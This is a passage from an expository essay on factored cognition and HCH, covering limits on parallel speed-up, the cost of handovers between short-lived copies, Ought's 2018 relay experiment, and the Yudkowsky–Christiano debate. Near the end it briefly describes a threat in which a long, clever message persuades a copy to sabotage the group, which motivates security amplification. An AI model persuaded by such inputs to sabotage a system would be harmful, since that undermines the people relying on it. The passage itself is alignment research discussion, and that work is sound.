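The person who sets the puzzle can skip the chain because she knows that 77 is 7 × 11. She multiplies (7 − 1) by (11 − 1) to get 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and Euler's theorem lets her replace 1,024 with its remainder when divided by 60, which is 4. So the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Anyone who can factor n can do the same, but when n is the product of two large primes, known factoring methods take far longer than the squarings.

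Rivest and colleagues wrote that repeated squaring "seems" to be intrinsically sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to parallelise it to any large degree. They had no proof. If the number of squarings grows only polynomially with the length of n, the problem is in P, so proving that it isn't in NC would also prove that NC differs from P, which would be a major discovery.

In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this kind, with about 80 trillion squarings. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, 15 years earlier than expected. He ran an ordinary PC processor for three and a half years, at about 720,000 squarings a second. Another team, with special hardware and a better way of squaring, expected to need only two months. Fabrot and the other team both did the squarings in order and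 saved time by making each one faster. Copies of a person could also save time with better tools for each step, but more people wouldn't have helped Fabrot or the other team much.

That is true only for realistic numbers of copies. With unlimited copies, each could test a different possible factor of n. One would find a factor, and the group could then take the puzzle-setter's shortcut. A 600-digit number that is a product of two primes has a prime factor of at most 300 digits, so about 10³⁰⁰ copies would be enough.

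### A limit with a proof

Researchers have proved a different kind of limit for two people who each hold half of the information. In pointer chasing, Alice and Bob each have a private list of n numbers, and every number is a position in the other's list. They start at position 1 of Alice's list, use the number there as the position to read in Bob's list, use the number they find there as the next position to read in Alice's, and so on for k steps. They have to say whether the last number is odd or even.

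Say Alice's list is 3, 1, 4, 2 and Bob's is 2, 4, 2, 1, and k is 4. Alice's first number is 3, Bob's third is 2, Alice's second is 1, and Bob's first is 2, so the answer is "even". If they take turns sending the number they have just looked up, they need k messages of about log n bits each. With a million numbers in each list and ten steps, this comes to about 200 bits.

Now suppose that Alice still speaks first but they may send only nine messages. They can still find the answer if they tell each other at the start whether each number in their lists is odd or even. Whoever sends the ninth message then already knows the answer, but saving that one message takes about two million extra bits. In *Rounds in Communication Complexity Revisited*, Nisan and Wigderson (1991) proved that, under this limit, any method that must always be right has to send on the order of n − k log n bits, which here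 is nearly a million.

Methods that may sometimes be wrong can require less communication. For longer chains, Nisan and Wigderson have Alice and Bob choose 10n/k positions at random and tell each other the numbers at those positions. If the chain lands on one of them, the other person already knows where it leads, so they can skip a message. In a chain of 1,000 steps through lists of a million, they would share the numbers at only 1% of the positions, and the chain would miss all of them about once in 23,000 tries. Even so, they would send about 400,000 bits in advance, compared with 20,000 for following the whole chain.

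*Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) proves that any method with one message too few must send on the order of n/k + k bits to be right two-thirds of the time on random lists. For ten steps (k) and a million numbers (n), that is about 100,000 bits, again ignoring constants.

These results don't rest on any conjecture. They hold however fast Alice and Bob can calculate, because they are slowed by not having seen each other's lists. Two copies that have read different archives are in the same position if every document refers to one in the other archive. They can take turns sending short messages, or one can try to send the other a large part of an archive.

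The result depends on having only two participants. *Clique here* (2016), a paper on fully connected networks, studies n participants with one list each and a chain that passes through each list once. In every round, each participant can send a short message to each of the others. The standard method, pointer doubling, needs a number of rounds proportional to log n, and the paper gives a slightly faster method.

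Pointer doubling combines neighbouring lists before anyone knows where the chain will enter them. One person can combine the first two lists into a single list that gives, for every possible starting position, where the chain will be after both. Others can do the same for the third and fourth lists at the same time. With 1,024 lists, ten rounds of combining give one list for the whole chain, and only then does anyone need the starting position to look up the result.

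### One copy for every possible state

The same method can, in principle, compress years of thought into hours. Suppose the long thinker's state of mind fits into S bits, so there are 2^S possible states, and each state determines her state ten minutes later. Each possible state goes to a different copy, who has ten minutes to work out the next one. Together, their answers form a table that covers every ten minutes of the long thinker's thought, though nobody yet knows which entries she will use.

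Here is the table for a thinker with only eight possible states, or three bits. She starts in A and stays in H once she gets there, because H is the state in which she has reached her conclusion.

| State now | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | D | F | H | G | B | C | E | H |
| After 20 minutes | G | C | H | E | F | H | B | H |
| After 40 minutes | B | H | H | F | H | H | C | H |
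| After 80 minutes | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H |

The copies only need to think to fill in the first row. To fill in the second, a copy uses the first row to look up where the thinker goes from a given state, and then where she goes from there. From A she goes to D, and from D to G, so the second row lists G for A. Each later row is filled in the same way from the one above it. After three doublings, the copies know that she will have reached her conclusion within 80 minutes, wherever she began.

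A thousand days contain 144,000 periods of ten minutes. Seventeen doublings cover only 131,072 periods, so the copies need 18, which cover 262,144. Overshooting does no harm because a thinker who has finished stays where she is. If each doubling also takes ten minutes, the copies need 190 minutes, including the first ten, to find out what she would conclude after 1,000 days.

The number of copies needed doubles with each bit of state. A 20-bit state needs 2²⁰ copies, or about a million. A 300-bit state, which can store only 37 typed characters, needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ copies, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). If the state filled the one-gigabyte file in Christiano's definition, the number of copies would have about 2.4 billion digits.

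Ladner and Fischer published the method in *Parallel Prefix Computation* in 1980, for machines with a fixed, finite set of states. Such a machine reads a string of symbols, and each symbol changes its state according to a rule. Ladner and Fischer treat each symbol as a function that turns any possible state into the next one. Combining these functions is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't affect the result, so processors can combine the functions in the middle of the string without waiting for the result from the beginning. The time then grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

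Their example is binary addition, where the state is a single bit that records whether there is a carry from the column to the right. If both digits in a column are 0, the column never passes on a carry. If both are 1, it always does, and if they differ, it passes on whatever it receives. Each column's rule is therefore known immediately, before the carry arrives. For 64-digit binary numbers, this gives a circuit in which no signal goes through more than 14 gates.

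The method is practical when there are few states. Mytkowicz, Musuvathi and Schulte use it in *Data-Parallel Finite-State Machines* for tasks such as searching text for patterns and decoding compressed files. Their program follows the transitions from every possible state, which breaks the dependence between steps.

It also works for a computation of any length, as long as the memory stays small. A thinker with a 20-bit state has about a million possible states. If she hasn't finished after that many ten-minute periods, which is about 20 years, she must have been in some state twice and will repeat the same cycle forever. Twenty doublings are therefore enough to find any conclusion she will ever reach. Williams cites the general result that a computation with s bits of memory has a circuit whose depth is of order s², however long the computation would take on one machine. The depth is of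 this order because there can be about s doublings, and each needs about s layers of gates to pick out the right entry. The number of gates, however, grows exponentially with s. The shallow trees that solve PSPACE problems by guessing halfway states also reduce depth by using enormous breadth.

Applied to a person, all this is only an illustration. Ladner and Fischer's proof is about finite-state machines, and nobody knows how to list the states of a mind. A copy of the long thinker can't put herself into an arbitrary mental state by reading a description of it, and the long thinker may also read or hear something new during her 1,000 days. (The copies could handle the news by making a separate table for each period, if they had it all in advance.)

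The construction fits a relay much better. In a relay, as in Turing's argument, a note takes the place of a state of mind. If a copy always responds to the same note in the same way, the assembly needs one copy for every possible note. But a one-page note of 2,000 characters at eight bits each has about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ possible versions. Most are gibberish, but even at one bit per character, a common rough estimate for English prose, about 10⁶⁰⁰ remain.

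So enough copies can shorten a long chain, but the number needed is usually far too large. This construction is compatible with the conjecture that NC differs from P, because the conjecture concerns polynomially many processors and the construction uses exponentially many.

### Assemblies without a deadline

Whether a chain can be shortened matters very little for HCH as Christiano defined it. The definition sets no deadline for the top copy's reply, so the copies can ask their questions one at a time and make the chain as long as necessary. A relay of 80 trillion copies, each with a computer, could solve Rivest's puzzle by doing one squaring each, and Alice and Bob may send their tenth message.

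The limits on parallel speed-up apply only when the tree has to be shallow. This happens when real people have to finish within a few weeks, when an AI developer can run only a few rounds of questions, and in any flat crowd. Such a group may fail at a task that the same people could do in sequence, and we would learn little about HCH from its failure.

Without a deadline, the limit is how much fits into one copy's time and messages. At 250 words a minute, a copy with ten minutes can read about 2,500 words if she does nothing else. Reading a gigabyte of plain text at that speed would take about 460 days without a break. More copies can share the reading, and a longer chain can continue it, but each copy still has only ten minutes. If the next step in an argument depends on having all of that text in mind at once, the copies can take that step only if somebody finds a way to divide it or compress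 the text into a note that a newcomer can use.

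## What is lost when one thinker hands over to the next?

When one brief thinker hands over to the next, the new thinker gets only what was written down, whereas a long thinker returns from a break with her memory of the problem. Turing's clerk loses nothing in a handover, because his note contains everything that affects the next step. But someone working on a hard problem usually has more in her head than she could put in a note. She may have a half-formed idea that she can't yet state, or a feeling that one approach is more promising. She has also become quicker at the kind of work the problem requires, and tends to recall the right fact when she needs it.

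A copy keeps everything the original knew at the time of copying. If Hugh is a chess master, so is every copy of Hugh, and nobody has to leave him notes explaining the rules. The copies lack only what he would have learned while working on the question, which may be very little if the question takes an afternoon, or most of what he needs if it takes ten years.

### Why experts survive interruptions

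*The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise* (Delaney, 2018) reviews research on how experts keep track of what they are doing. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a beginner, a strong amateur and a master, and asked them to reproduce each position from memory. The master did much better than the others when the positions could arise in a game, but all three did about equally well when the pieces stood at random. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and remembering a few groups instead of many separate pieces, not simply from a better memory. Estimates of how many such patterns a master knows go as high as 100,000.

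Chase and Simon thought the master held labels for these chunks in short-term memory, which stores only a few items and loses them quickly. If so, an unrelated task between seeing the board and reproducing it should have wiped out the labels. Neil Charness tried this in 1976 and found that it made almost no difference to how well players reproduced the board.

In *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995), Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch explained this by proposing that skilled people store the current state of their work in long-term memory as they go, linked to cues that can each bring back a large amount of material. Hambrick's (1998) summary of the paper describes a waiter who remembered dinner orders by linking each new item to earlier orders from the same category, such as main courses. The skill is specific to a domain, so a chess master has an enormous working memory for chess but an ordinary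 one for everything else.

According to Foroughi (2015), the theory predicts that an interruption will cause no forgetting if the information is already in long-term memory in this organised form and the person has a cue in mind that leads back to it.

McNamara and Kintsch, in *Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, tested how much time readers need to find their place after an interruption. They had 72 undergraduates read eight-sentence paragraphs, interrupting them with arithmetic problems or unrelated sentences. Some students read about familiar subjects such as body fat, and others about unfamiliar ones such as Fourier transformations. When an unrelated sentence followed every sentence of a familiar text, students took about 0.4 seconds longer per sentence, roughly the time it takes to retrieve one item from long-term memory. When interruptions came in the middle of sentences in unfamiliar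 texts, the delay was longer, about 1.3 seconds with unrelated sentences and 1.8 seconds with arithmetic. Students remembered about as much of the text whether or not they were interrupted.

Longer interruptions can also be harmless. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma (2006), in *Surviving task interruptions*, interrupted readers for 30 seconds with an interactive task and found no effect on their memory, however difficult that task was. The interruptions did impair memory when the text appeared too fast for readers to store it properly. Some later experiments found that long and demanding interruptions impair comprehension, at least in people with low working memory capacity. Delaney reports small effects of this kind in chess as well, but is still surprised by how much survives.

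The long thinker's years of thinking consist of thousands of sessions, separated by breaks to eat and sleep. She can resume after each break because her memory contains what the cues refer to. But a copy in the relay who has never seen the material fails the first of the two conditions, because she has nothing in long-term memory for a cue to retrieve. Suppose a mathematician writes "try Anna's trick on the odd case" before going home. In the morning, these words may bring back two hours of work. A copy who never did that work would first have to find out what the note refers to.

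So someone writing a note for a copy has to include the material itself, which takes longer to write and much longer to read. A ten-minute limit may also cut a thinker off in the middle of a thought that she could have finished if she had chosen when to stop. The mid-sentence interruptions suggest that this does more harm when the material is unfamiliar.

Losing the predecessor's state of mind can help. Delaney cites a 2008 study by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, which found that the patterns chess masters recognised early could constrain their later thinking about a position. A fresh player would not start out stuck, but a copy of the same master knows the same patterns and may well get stuck within her first minute.

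### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a more fundamental reason to doubt that notes are enough. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). We can recognise a friend's face among a thousand others but usually can't say how we do it. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he described a medical student who attends lectures on chest X-rays. At first she sees only the heart and ribs with a few blotches between them, and the experts seem to be making things up. After some weeks of looking and listening, she begins to see the lungs, and eventually the signs of disease. A better description on the first day wouldn't have saved her those weeks, because she couldn't yet have seen what it referred to.

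Polanyi thought that research also depends on tacit knowledge. In the *Meno*, Plato had asked how anyone can search for the solution to a problem, since if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't, you won't recognise it when you find it. Polanyi answered that a good researcher senses something hidden, and can tell that she is getting closer to it before she can say what it is. If he is right, a thinker in the third year of a project may be following a sense of direction that she can't put into her notes.

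A thinker can often write down a judgment based on tacit knowledge, even if she can't explain how she reached it. A radiologist can report a suspicious shadow in the left lung, and a mathematician can write that she would bet three to one on approach B. The next person can act on these judgments without sharing the skill behind them. But if approach B develops in a way the mathematician didn't foresee, her successor has only her old hunch to go on, whereas she would have formed a new one.

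Tacit knowledge can also be passed on. The medical student acquired it by practising on examples with help from people who already had it, and a copy could do the same if the relay kept the examples. But if the practice takes longer than a session, each copy has to stop before she has the skill, and the next one has to start again.

Delaney describes a 1990 study in which Ericsson and Harris trained a woman who had never played chess to memorise chess positions. She learned to do it in 50 hours, but she stored the positions in a way that helped her only to put the pieces back on the board, not to play. To choose good moves, a player has to store a position in a way that supports planning, which takes much longer to learn.

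Someone who already has a related skill can learn a new one much faster. The memory expert Rajan had trained himself to memorise digits. After eight practice sessions, he could recall sequences of 26 symbols such as @ and # by converting them into digits. This suggests that handovers are a bigger problem for the copies when the question is further from what the original person already knew.

### A model of the handover cost

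We can get a rough idea of the cost of handovers by treating it as reading time. Suppose that each person in a relay has a session of s minutes and spends r of them absorbing the notes. She then has s − r minutes for useful work. If the task needs W useful minutes in total, the relay needs

W / (s − r)

people, rounded up. Here are the results for ten-minute sessions and a task that needs 60 useful minutes:

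| Minutes spent reading | Useful minutes per person | People needed | Combined time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 60 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 100 minutes |
| 8 | 2 | 30 | 5 hours |
| 9 | 1 | 60 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 0 | the relay never finishes | no limit |

As reading takes up more of a ten-minute session, the number of people needed rises slowly at first and then very fast. It doubles when reading goes from eight minutes to nine, and at ten minutes the task becomes impossible. Longer sessions help most when reading takes up nearly all the time. With nine minutes of reading, 20-minute sessions would reduce the number of people from 60 to six, and the combined time from ten hours to two.

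The formula assumes that r stays the same, but r tends to grow as the work advances, because each new thinker has more results to read and more code to understand. The notes also have to list the approaches that failed, or somebody will try them again.

Suppose the problem itself takes two minutes to read, and every five minutes of useful work add another minute of reading for everyone who comes later. The first person has eight useful minutes. The second has to read for 3.6 minutes and has 6.4 left, and the third has 5.12. Each person gets 80% as much done as the one before, so even an endless relay can never complete more than

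8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … = 40

useful minutes. The task needs 60, so it will never be finished, although nobody ever runs out of time completely. With 20-minute sessions, the ceiling rises to 90 useful minutes, and five people can complete the task. In general, if the problem takes r₀ minutes to read and each useful minute adds c minutes of reading, the ceiling is (s − r₀)/c.

Short sessions can therefore limit how far the work gets, as well as slow it down, and adding more people won't raise that limit.

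Real notes don't grow this regularly, and people can keep them short by leaving things out. But then a successor may have to spend time rediscovering what is missing, or may never notice that it is missing. Writing notes also takes time, which r should include. The long thinker loses some time and information too, since she forgets things and has to reread her own notes after a holiday. The relay's disadvantage is how much more someone new to the problem loses than she does.

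### The relay experiment

Between September and November 2018, Ought tried out a relay, which the programmer Buck Shlegeris had proposed as a game. He suspected that the slowdown would depend heavily on the task and the length of each session. Ten seconds per person seemed hopeless to him, but two weeks sounded much easier. He thought he could build the visible part of an app in ten-minute pieces in less than twice the usual time, because the next step is usually obvious. But he doubted that any number of copies of him, working in ten-minute pieces without translation software, could turn a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

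The players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. A simple one is to find how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player who had seen none of this then took over for the next ten minutes. The relay ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the website could check automatically.

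Ought recruited 103 volunteer programmers. They began 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four in 48 hours of combined work.

Some relays went smoothly. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and found the answer. After 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange, the final answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. Seven players made good progress on Empty Chairs but didn't solve it.

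The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program kept a record of which digits had already appeared, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The program would reject 9876543210, for instance, because the 9 occurs only at the beginning. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and Ought thought it probably contributed to the failure. Finding such a mistake requires understanding both the problem and the code, and by then the code was too long and complicated for a player to understand easily in ten minutes.

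One of the players later wrote that the game felt like working with herself across time, as when she returned to a project she had dropped for a while. If the notes didn't include a next step, she lost time and effort working one out. Sometimes she could follow the solution so far and continue. At other times, she opened a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took the whole ten minutes, as in the bottom row of the table, where r equals s. She made the most progress when someone had left a clear task. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the relay needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and she could write one without understanding the rest of the problem.

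Ought warned against concluding from four solutions in 40 attempts that relays don't work. It had not run a controlled comparison with people working alone, and it thought players might improve as they learned to divide problems and coordinate. It concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" on such problems. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said he couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software.

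Another reason for caution is that many relays may have had too little time. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, so many stopped before they had used much more time than one person might have needed. We don't know whether they would have succeeded with twice as long. The 41-person relay is better evidence of a real obstacle, because it used more than four times the upper estimate.

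Unlike the copies in HCH, the players were also different people, with their own habits of programming and note-taking. Shlegeris had expected differences in programming style to slow handovers. A copy would find her predecessor's code easier to read because she would have written it the same way. For the same reason, she might be more likely to overlook her predecessor's mistakes.

### Can better notes solve the problem?

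During the experiment, players began to write notes with their successors in mind. They put labels in square brackets and crossed out text that no longer mattered, so newcomers could see what to skip. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, some players spent their turns cleaning up the document and writing clear next steps.

One reader of the results proposed assigning every nth person only to reorganise the notes. Otherwise, a player may spend most of her turn trying to make progress before she gives up and starts tidying. At least one group had come up with a similar plan by itself.

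In the model with growing notes, adding a few editors can let a relay finish a task that no number of workers could finish alone. Suppose that after every three workers, an editor cuts the notes back to two minutes of reading. The notes take her about six minutes to read, so she has about four to rewrite them. Each group of three workers contributes 19.5 useful minutes, so ten workers and three editors can complete the 60-minute task.

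This assumes that the editor can shorten the notes without losing anything that matters later. She often can when the problem is well understood, since one sentence may be enough to explain why a long series of attempts failed. If nobody understands the problem yet, she has to guess what will matter. She also has to start shortening the notes before they become too long for her to read.

Another way to reduce r is to give people tasks that need no context, like the test for prime numbers. Goldhaber came to think that someone dividing up a problem should first decide what each part has to return. A worker who knows she must write a function that takes a number and returns "prime" or "not prime" can ignore everything else. Shlegeris had suggested keeping a list of such tasks at the top of the notes. The first player might write down three possible approaches, ask for a short report on each,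 and leave instructions for later players to read the reports, pursue the best approach, and go back to the reports to choose again if it failed.

Links to shared material can help for a similar reason. If the notes are a short summary with links to the details, a newcomer can read just the summary and the part she needs, however large the archive has become. Goldhaber wanted software that would let one player hide details from the next in this way. This works well when a player knows which part she needs, but it helps less with a mistake like the one in Pandigital Step Numbers, because nobody knows which line to open.

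More complete notes are not always better. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues had people take turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person could pass on only limited information. Passing on a theory of how the wheel worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because the theory led people to stop experimenting too early. A note about which paths are promising may have the same effect if its writer was wrong.

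All these remedies reduce the time a newcomer spends reading or the amount she needs to know. They help least when the next step depends on knowing a lot of material so well that the relevant parts come to mind without being looked up. A newcomer can follow a link to a fact she knows she needs, but experts often have the advantage of remembering relevant facts they wouldn't have known to look for.

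### How short is too short?

In 2019, participants in an online discussion about factored cognition tried to work out how long a session needs to be. They considered the hypothetical model whose operator can choose the thinking time, and asked whether 1,000 days would involve anything that doesn't already happen in ten minutes. One participant then asked more generally how few minutes of thinking about a question would allow every important kind of mental event that 1,000 days would allow.

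Very short periods of thinking clearly aren't enough. As another participant pointed out, a model trained only on the first moment of people's thinking would learn to read questions, or perhaps only their beginnings. To learn to answer them, it would need examples of people using what they had read. The dispute is about whether thinking changes in a similar way again after ten minutes, or after a week.

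The first participant also offered a more practical version, which is to find the smallest x at which learning to imitate x minutes of thinking is no easier than learning to imitate 1,000 days of it. He expected such a model to learn mostly from ordinary text and code, with ten-minute examples making up only a tiny part of its training. Some of that text was written by people who had thought for a year first, so the training would include the results of long thinking. This weakens the argument that the model could learn nothing about the later states of mind. But a finished paper usually leaves out most of what its author tried and felt, so the model would have to infer it.

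"What can happen in ten minutes" can refer to the kinds of steps a thinker takes or to what she notices while taking them. In her third year on a problem, the long thinker may still be comparing cases, recalling examples and checking steps, as she did on the first day, and perhaps she never does anything of a new kind. But her earlier work has changed how she thinks, so she may notice things she would have missed on the first day. A record of those ten minutes would then look quite different from a record of her first ten. A brief thinker is always in her first session, and only the notes left by earlier thinkers can make it resemble a later one.

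On this reading, x depends on the question and on the notes. For long division, it may be less than a minute. For the worst documents in Ought's relay, it was more than ten minutes. For reading X-rays, it would be weeks, unless the person already had the skill when copied. Better notes can lower x, but probably not below the time a person needs to practise whatever can't be written down. If a question requires years of such practice, ten-minute copies can answer it only with a method that doesn't require any of them to see the problem as the long thinker eventually does.

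## Can the group understand what no member has time to learn?

Some ideas take weeks to learn, however good the textbook is. If every copy starts out knowing only arithmetic and stops after a day, none will become fluent in calculus, but the long thinker will if she keeps studying. On a problem that needs calculus, the group can match her only if it can use ideas that no member has had time to master.

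In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI alignment, put this to Christiano as a challenge. He imagined copies of a smart person who knows only concrete arithmetic. Each copy runs for one day, long enough to get as far as algebra, and then stops for good. Yudkowsky asked how a system of such copies could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks, without just operating a machine that does the thinking for them.

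A program trains a neural network by adjusting the network's weights to reduce its error. It can choose better adjustments using the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the error changes in every direction. For a network with a million weights, the table would have a trillion entries, so Hessian-free optimization never builds it. Instead, it computes the table's effect on one direction at a time, for example by comparing the slopes at two nearby points.

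Anyone who has sat in an accelerating car has some feeling for a single second derivative. Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization because he knew of no everyday picture that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in an engineering design. Even if there is such a picture, he thought that someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. (He admitted that nobody used the method any more, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

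The copies could certainly do the calculations. For example, a network with only two weights, x and y, might have an error of x² + xy + 2y². The slopes are 2x + y in the x direction and x + 4y in the y direction. When both weights are 1, the slopes are 3 and 5. If x rises to 2, they become 5 and 6. The changes, 2 and 1, are the first column of the Hessian. A copy who learned algebra in the morning could work this out by the afternoon, but she would not know why anyone would want the result, and the inventor of the method had to know that.

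### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky kept asking Christiano what a large assembly would look like in practice. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, and none of them has any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

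The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. His replies convince people outside that they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese, since the man doesn't and rules can't understand anything. Yudkowsky thinks the whole room can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the man can't make it order the food he likes. Allowing him to change a symbol now and then wouldn't help, because he can't tell what the change would do.

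If one of the copies has to understand Hessian-free optimization, one day is too short. If none of them has to, the understanding must lie in the procedure they carry out together, and their judgment can't guide a procedure they don't understand. Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The proofs about passing on the state of a computation show that such a group could still get correct results, but only if somebody supplied the right program. Yudkowsky's main concern was that even good people wouldn't notice if the program was serving a bad purpose.

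The copies have one advantage over the man in the room, because they can each learn something different. One can study slopes, another tables of numbers, and a third what neural networks do. Aircraft companies work similarly, since no employee understands every part. But their employees have years of training, and the people who fit the parts together know a good deal about each one. In Yudkowsky's example, the copy who has to combine the findings has only one day to both learn what the others found and put it together.

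### Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky gave another example, a neural network that plays Go and finds better moves if it runs for longer. Someone might train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 rounds, run it for more rounds, and repeat. This fails if the original network can't keep improving forever, because nothing in the process checks whether its moves are getting better. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, does have such a check, because it searches through possible continuations and the rules of the game determine who has won.

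Christiano agreed that amplification, his term for combining copies into a more capable system, can't do better than letting the person think for as long as she likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time. It's fair to say that the group doesn't need to outdo the long thinker, but Yudkowsky doubted that people with so little time each would reach good enough answers. He was willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things", so his objection was largely to the one-day limit.

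Christiano also denied relying on the idea that good parts always make a good whole. He thought that a system goes wrong when some process within it optimises for the wrong thing. He planned to start with people who don't do this and combine them without introducing a process that does. They wouldn't all need to understand the whole, but they would need to know which ways of organising themselves are dangerous. He agreed with Yudkowsky that well-meaning copies could still set up a harmful process by accident.

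He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be split up, and hoped to settle it by running experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results. He ruled out the Hessian-free example as a test because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. But he believed the copies could do things that looked even harder to him.

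Yudkowsky later gave a reason to expect such experiments to go badly. He argued that much of what makes people intelligent happens without words. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it isn't fully intelligent, at least if she has only a reasonable amount of time. A group of one-day copies has a similar problem, because whatever a copy learns from experience but can't put into words is lost at the end of the day. He was also suspicious of using recursion to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve directly. People learn aerodynamics to build an aeroplane, he wrote, rather than assembling birds into platforms and platforms into bigger platforms. The recursion does work for chess, but whoever organises those copies already knows the method and could write it as a program.

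Christiano regarded the question as open. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The first possible reason he listed was that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a human, yet impossible to split up safely. Wei Dai won half the money, partly for arguing that how to remain cooperative and open to correction may be difficult to learn in small pieces.

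### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano, who posts as paulfchristiano, guessed that cousin_it's ten-level tree with pointers might get from no calculus to general relativity, depending on the human. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day would look like at each level of the tree, but nobody in the thread answered.

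It isn't hard to imagine a day near the bottom. Suppose a copy who knows algebra has to find out how fast x² grows when x is 3. She increases x to 3.01, sees that x² has grown by 0.0601, and divides by 0.01 to get 6.01. With a smaller increase, to 3.001, she gets 6.001, so she reports that the answer is probably 6. Another copy does the same for 5 and gets 10. A third sees both reports and guesses that the answer is always 2x. A fourth tries to prove it:

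((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

The right-hand side approaches 2x as h approaches 0. These copies have found a rule of calculus in a few hours, though none of them is fluent in calculus. So cousin_it's retort doesn't settle the matter. A person working alone needs to be fluent because she has to do every step herself, but a copy may need only enough calculus for one step.

General relativity is a much harder case because its concepts are built on top of each other. Its equations relate matter to the curvature of spacetime, which physicists define using tensors and their derivatives. A tensor is an array of numbers that transforms in a certain way when the coordinates change. Pointers might help, since a copy can use a label for "the curvature" and a list of rules for it without learning all the concepts underneath. If each layer takes a few hours to learn this way, one day is enough to work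 on any of them. But if working on curvature requires the feel for derivatives that people get only from months of practice, one day is too short for the upper layers, and adding a billion copies won't help because each of them also has only one day.

The person at the top would have a different problem. She might ask which theory of gravity best fits the observations and get back equations she can't read. She can ask other copies whether the theory explains why Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. If independent groups keep answering yes to questions like this, she has good reason to believe the theory without understanding it. She is better off than the man in the Chinese room because her judgment guides the result, though only on the points she knows to ask about.

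Christiano gave no calculation for his estimate. Making one would probably require first knowing how much of physics can be split up the way the growth of x² can.

### The four-year-old and the adult

Christiano was optimistic because of an idea he called universality. In computing, even a very simple machine can run any program if it has enough memory and time, so a more complicated machine may be faster but can't solve anything new. Christiano hoped that something similar is true of people, and that enough copies of a person above some threshold of ability could match any reasoning they need to.

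If someone asked a four-year-old about political economy and let her consult any number of copies of herself, her answer would probably be no better than her first reaction. An adult with only a few seconds to think would also do badly. But an adult with a few days can ask how to approach the question and has time to use the answer. Christiano thought the contrast was especially clear in chess, where the child would play terribly even with her copies, while the adult would probably play perfectly.

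The chess example also shows how hard it is to say what the child lacks. If somebody taught her to list every legal move and ask a copy about each, and she was patient enough to do it, her copies might also play perfectly. Perhaps she lacks only a method, and adults are above the threshold because they can find methods themselves. But they may be able to find them for chess but not for physics. The four-year-old doesn't know what she is missing, and an adult who was missing something equally important might not know either. Christiano accepted that if there is no threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that we will fail too. Even then, he thought our considered judgment would probably be much wiser than we are.

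He mentioned error correction as another possible source of a threshold, and we can calculate the threshold for majority voting. If three copies of a person are each wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is less than p if p is below one half and greater than p if it is above. With enough layers of voting, a group of copies of someone who is wrong 49% of the time is almost always right, while a group of copies of someone who is wrong 51% of the time is almost always wrong. But voting can only choose between answers that somebody has already thought of, so this gives no reason to expect a similar threshold for new ideas.

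### How simple can the questions become?

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers copies who see only very simple questions. He limits them this way for safety, because a long, clever message might persuade a copy to sabotage the group. The group therefore has to split every complicated question until the pieces are too simple to split further.

Splitting a question doesn't automatically make the pieces simpler. Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to come up when somebody picks questions at random. Half the time, this random process picks a larger question Q and then one of the N questions that people would ask while answering it. A piece Q′ therefore has a probability of at least

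(total probability of all the larger questions that lead to Q′) / 2N

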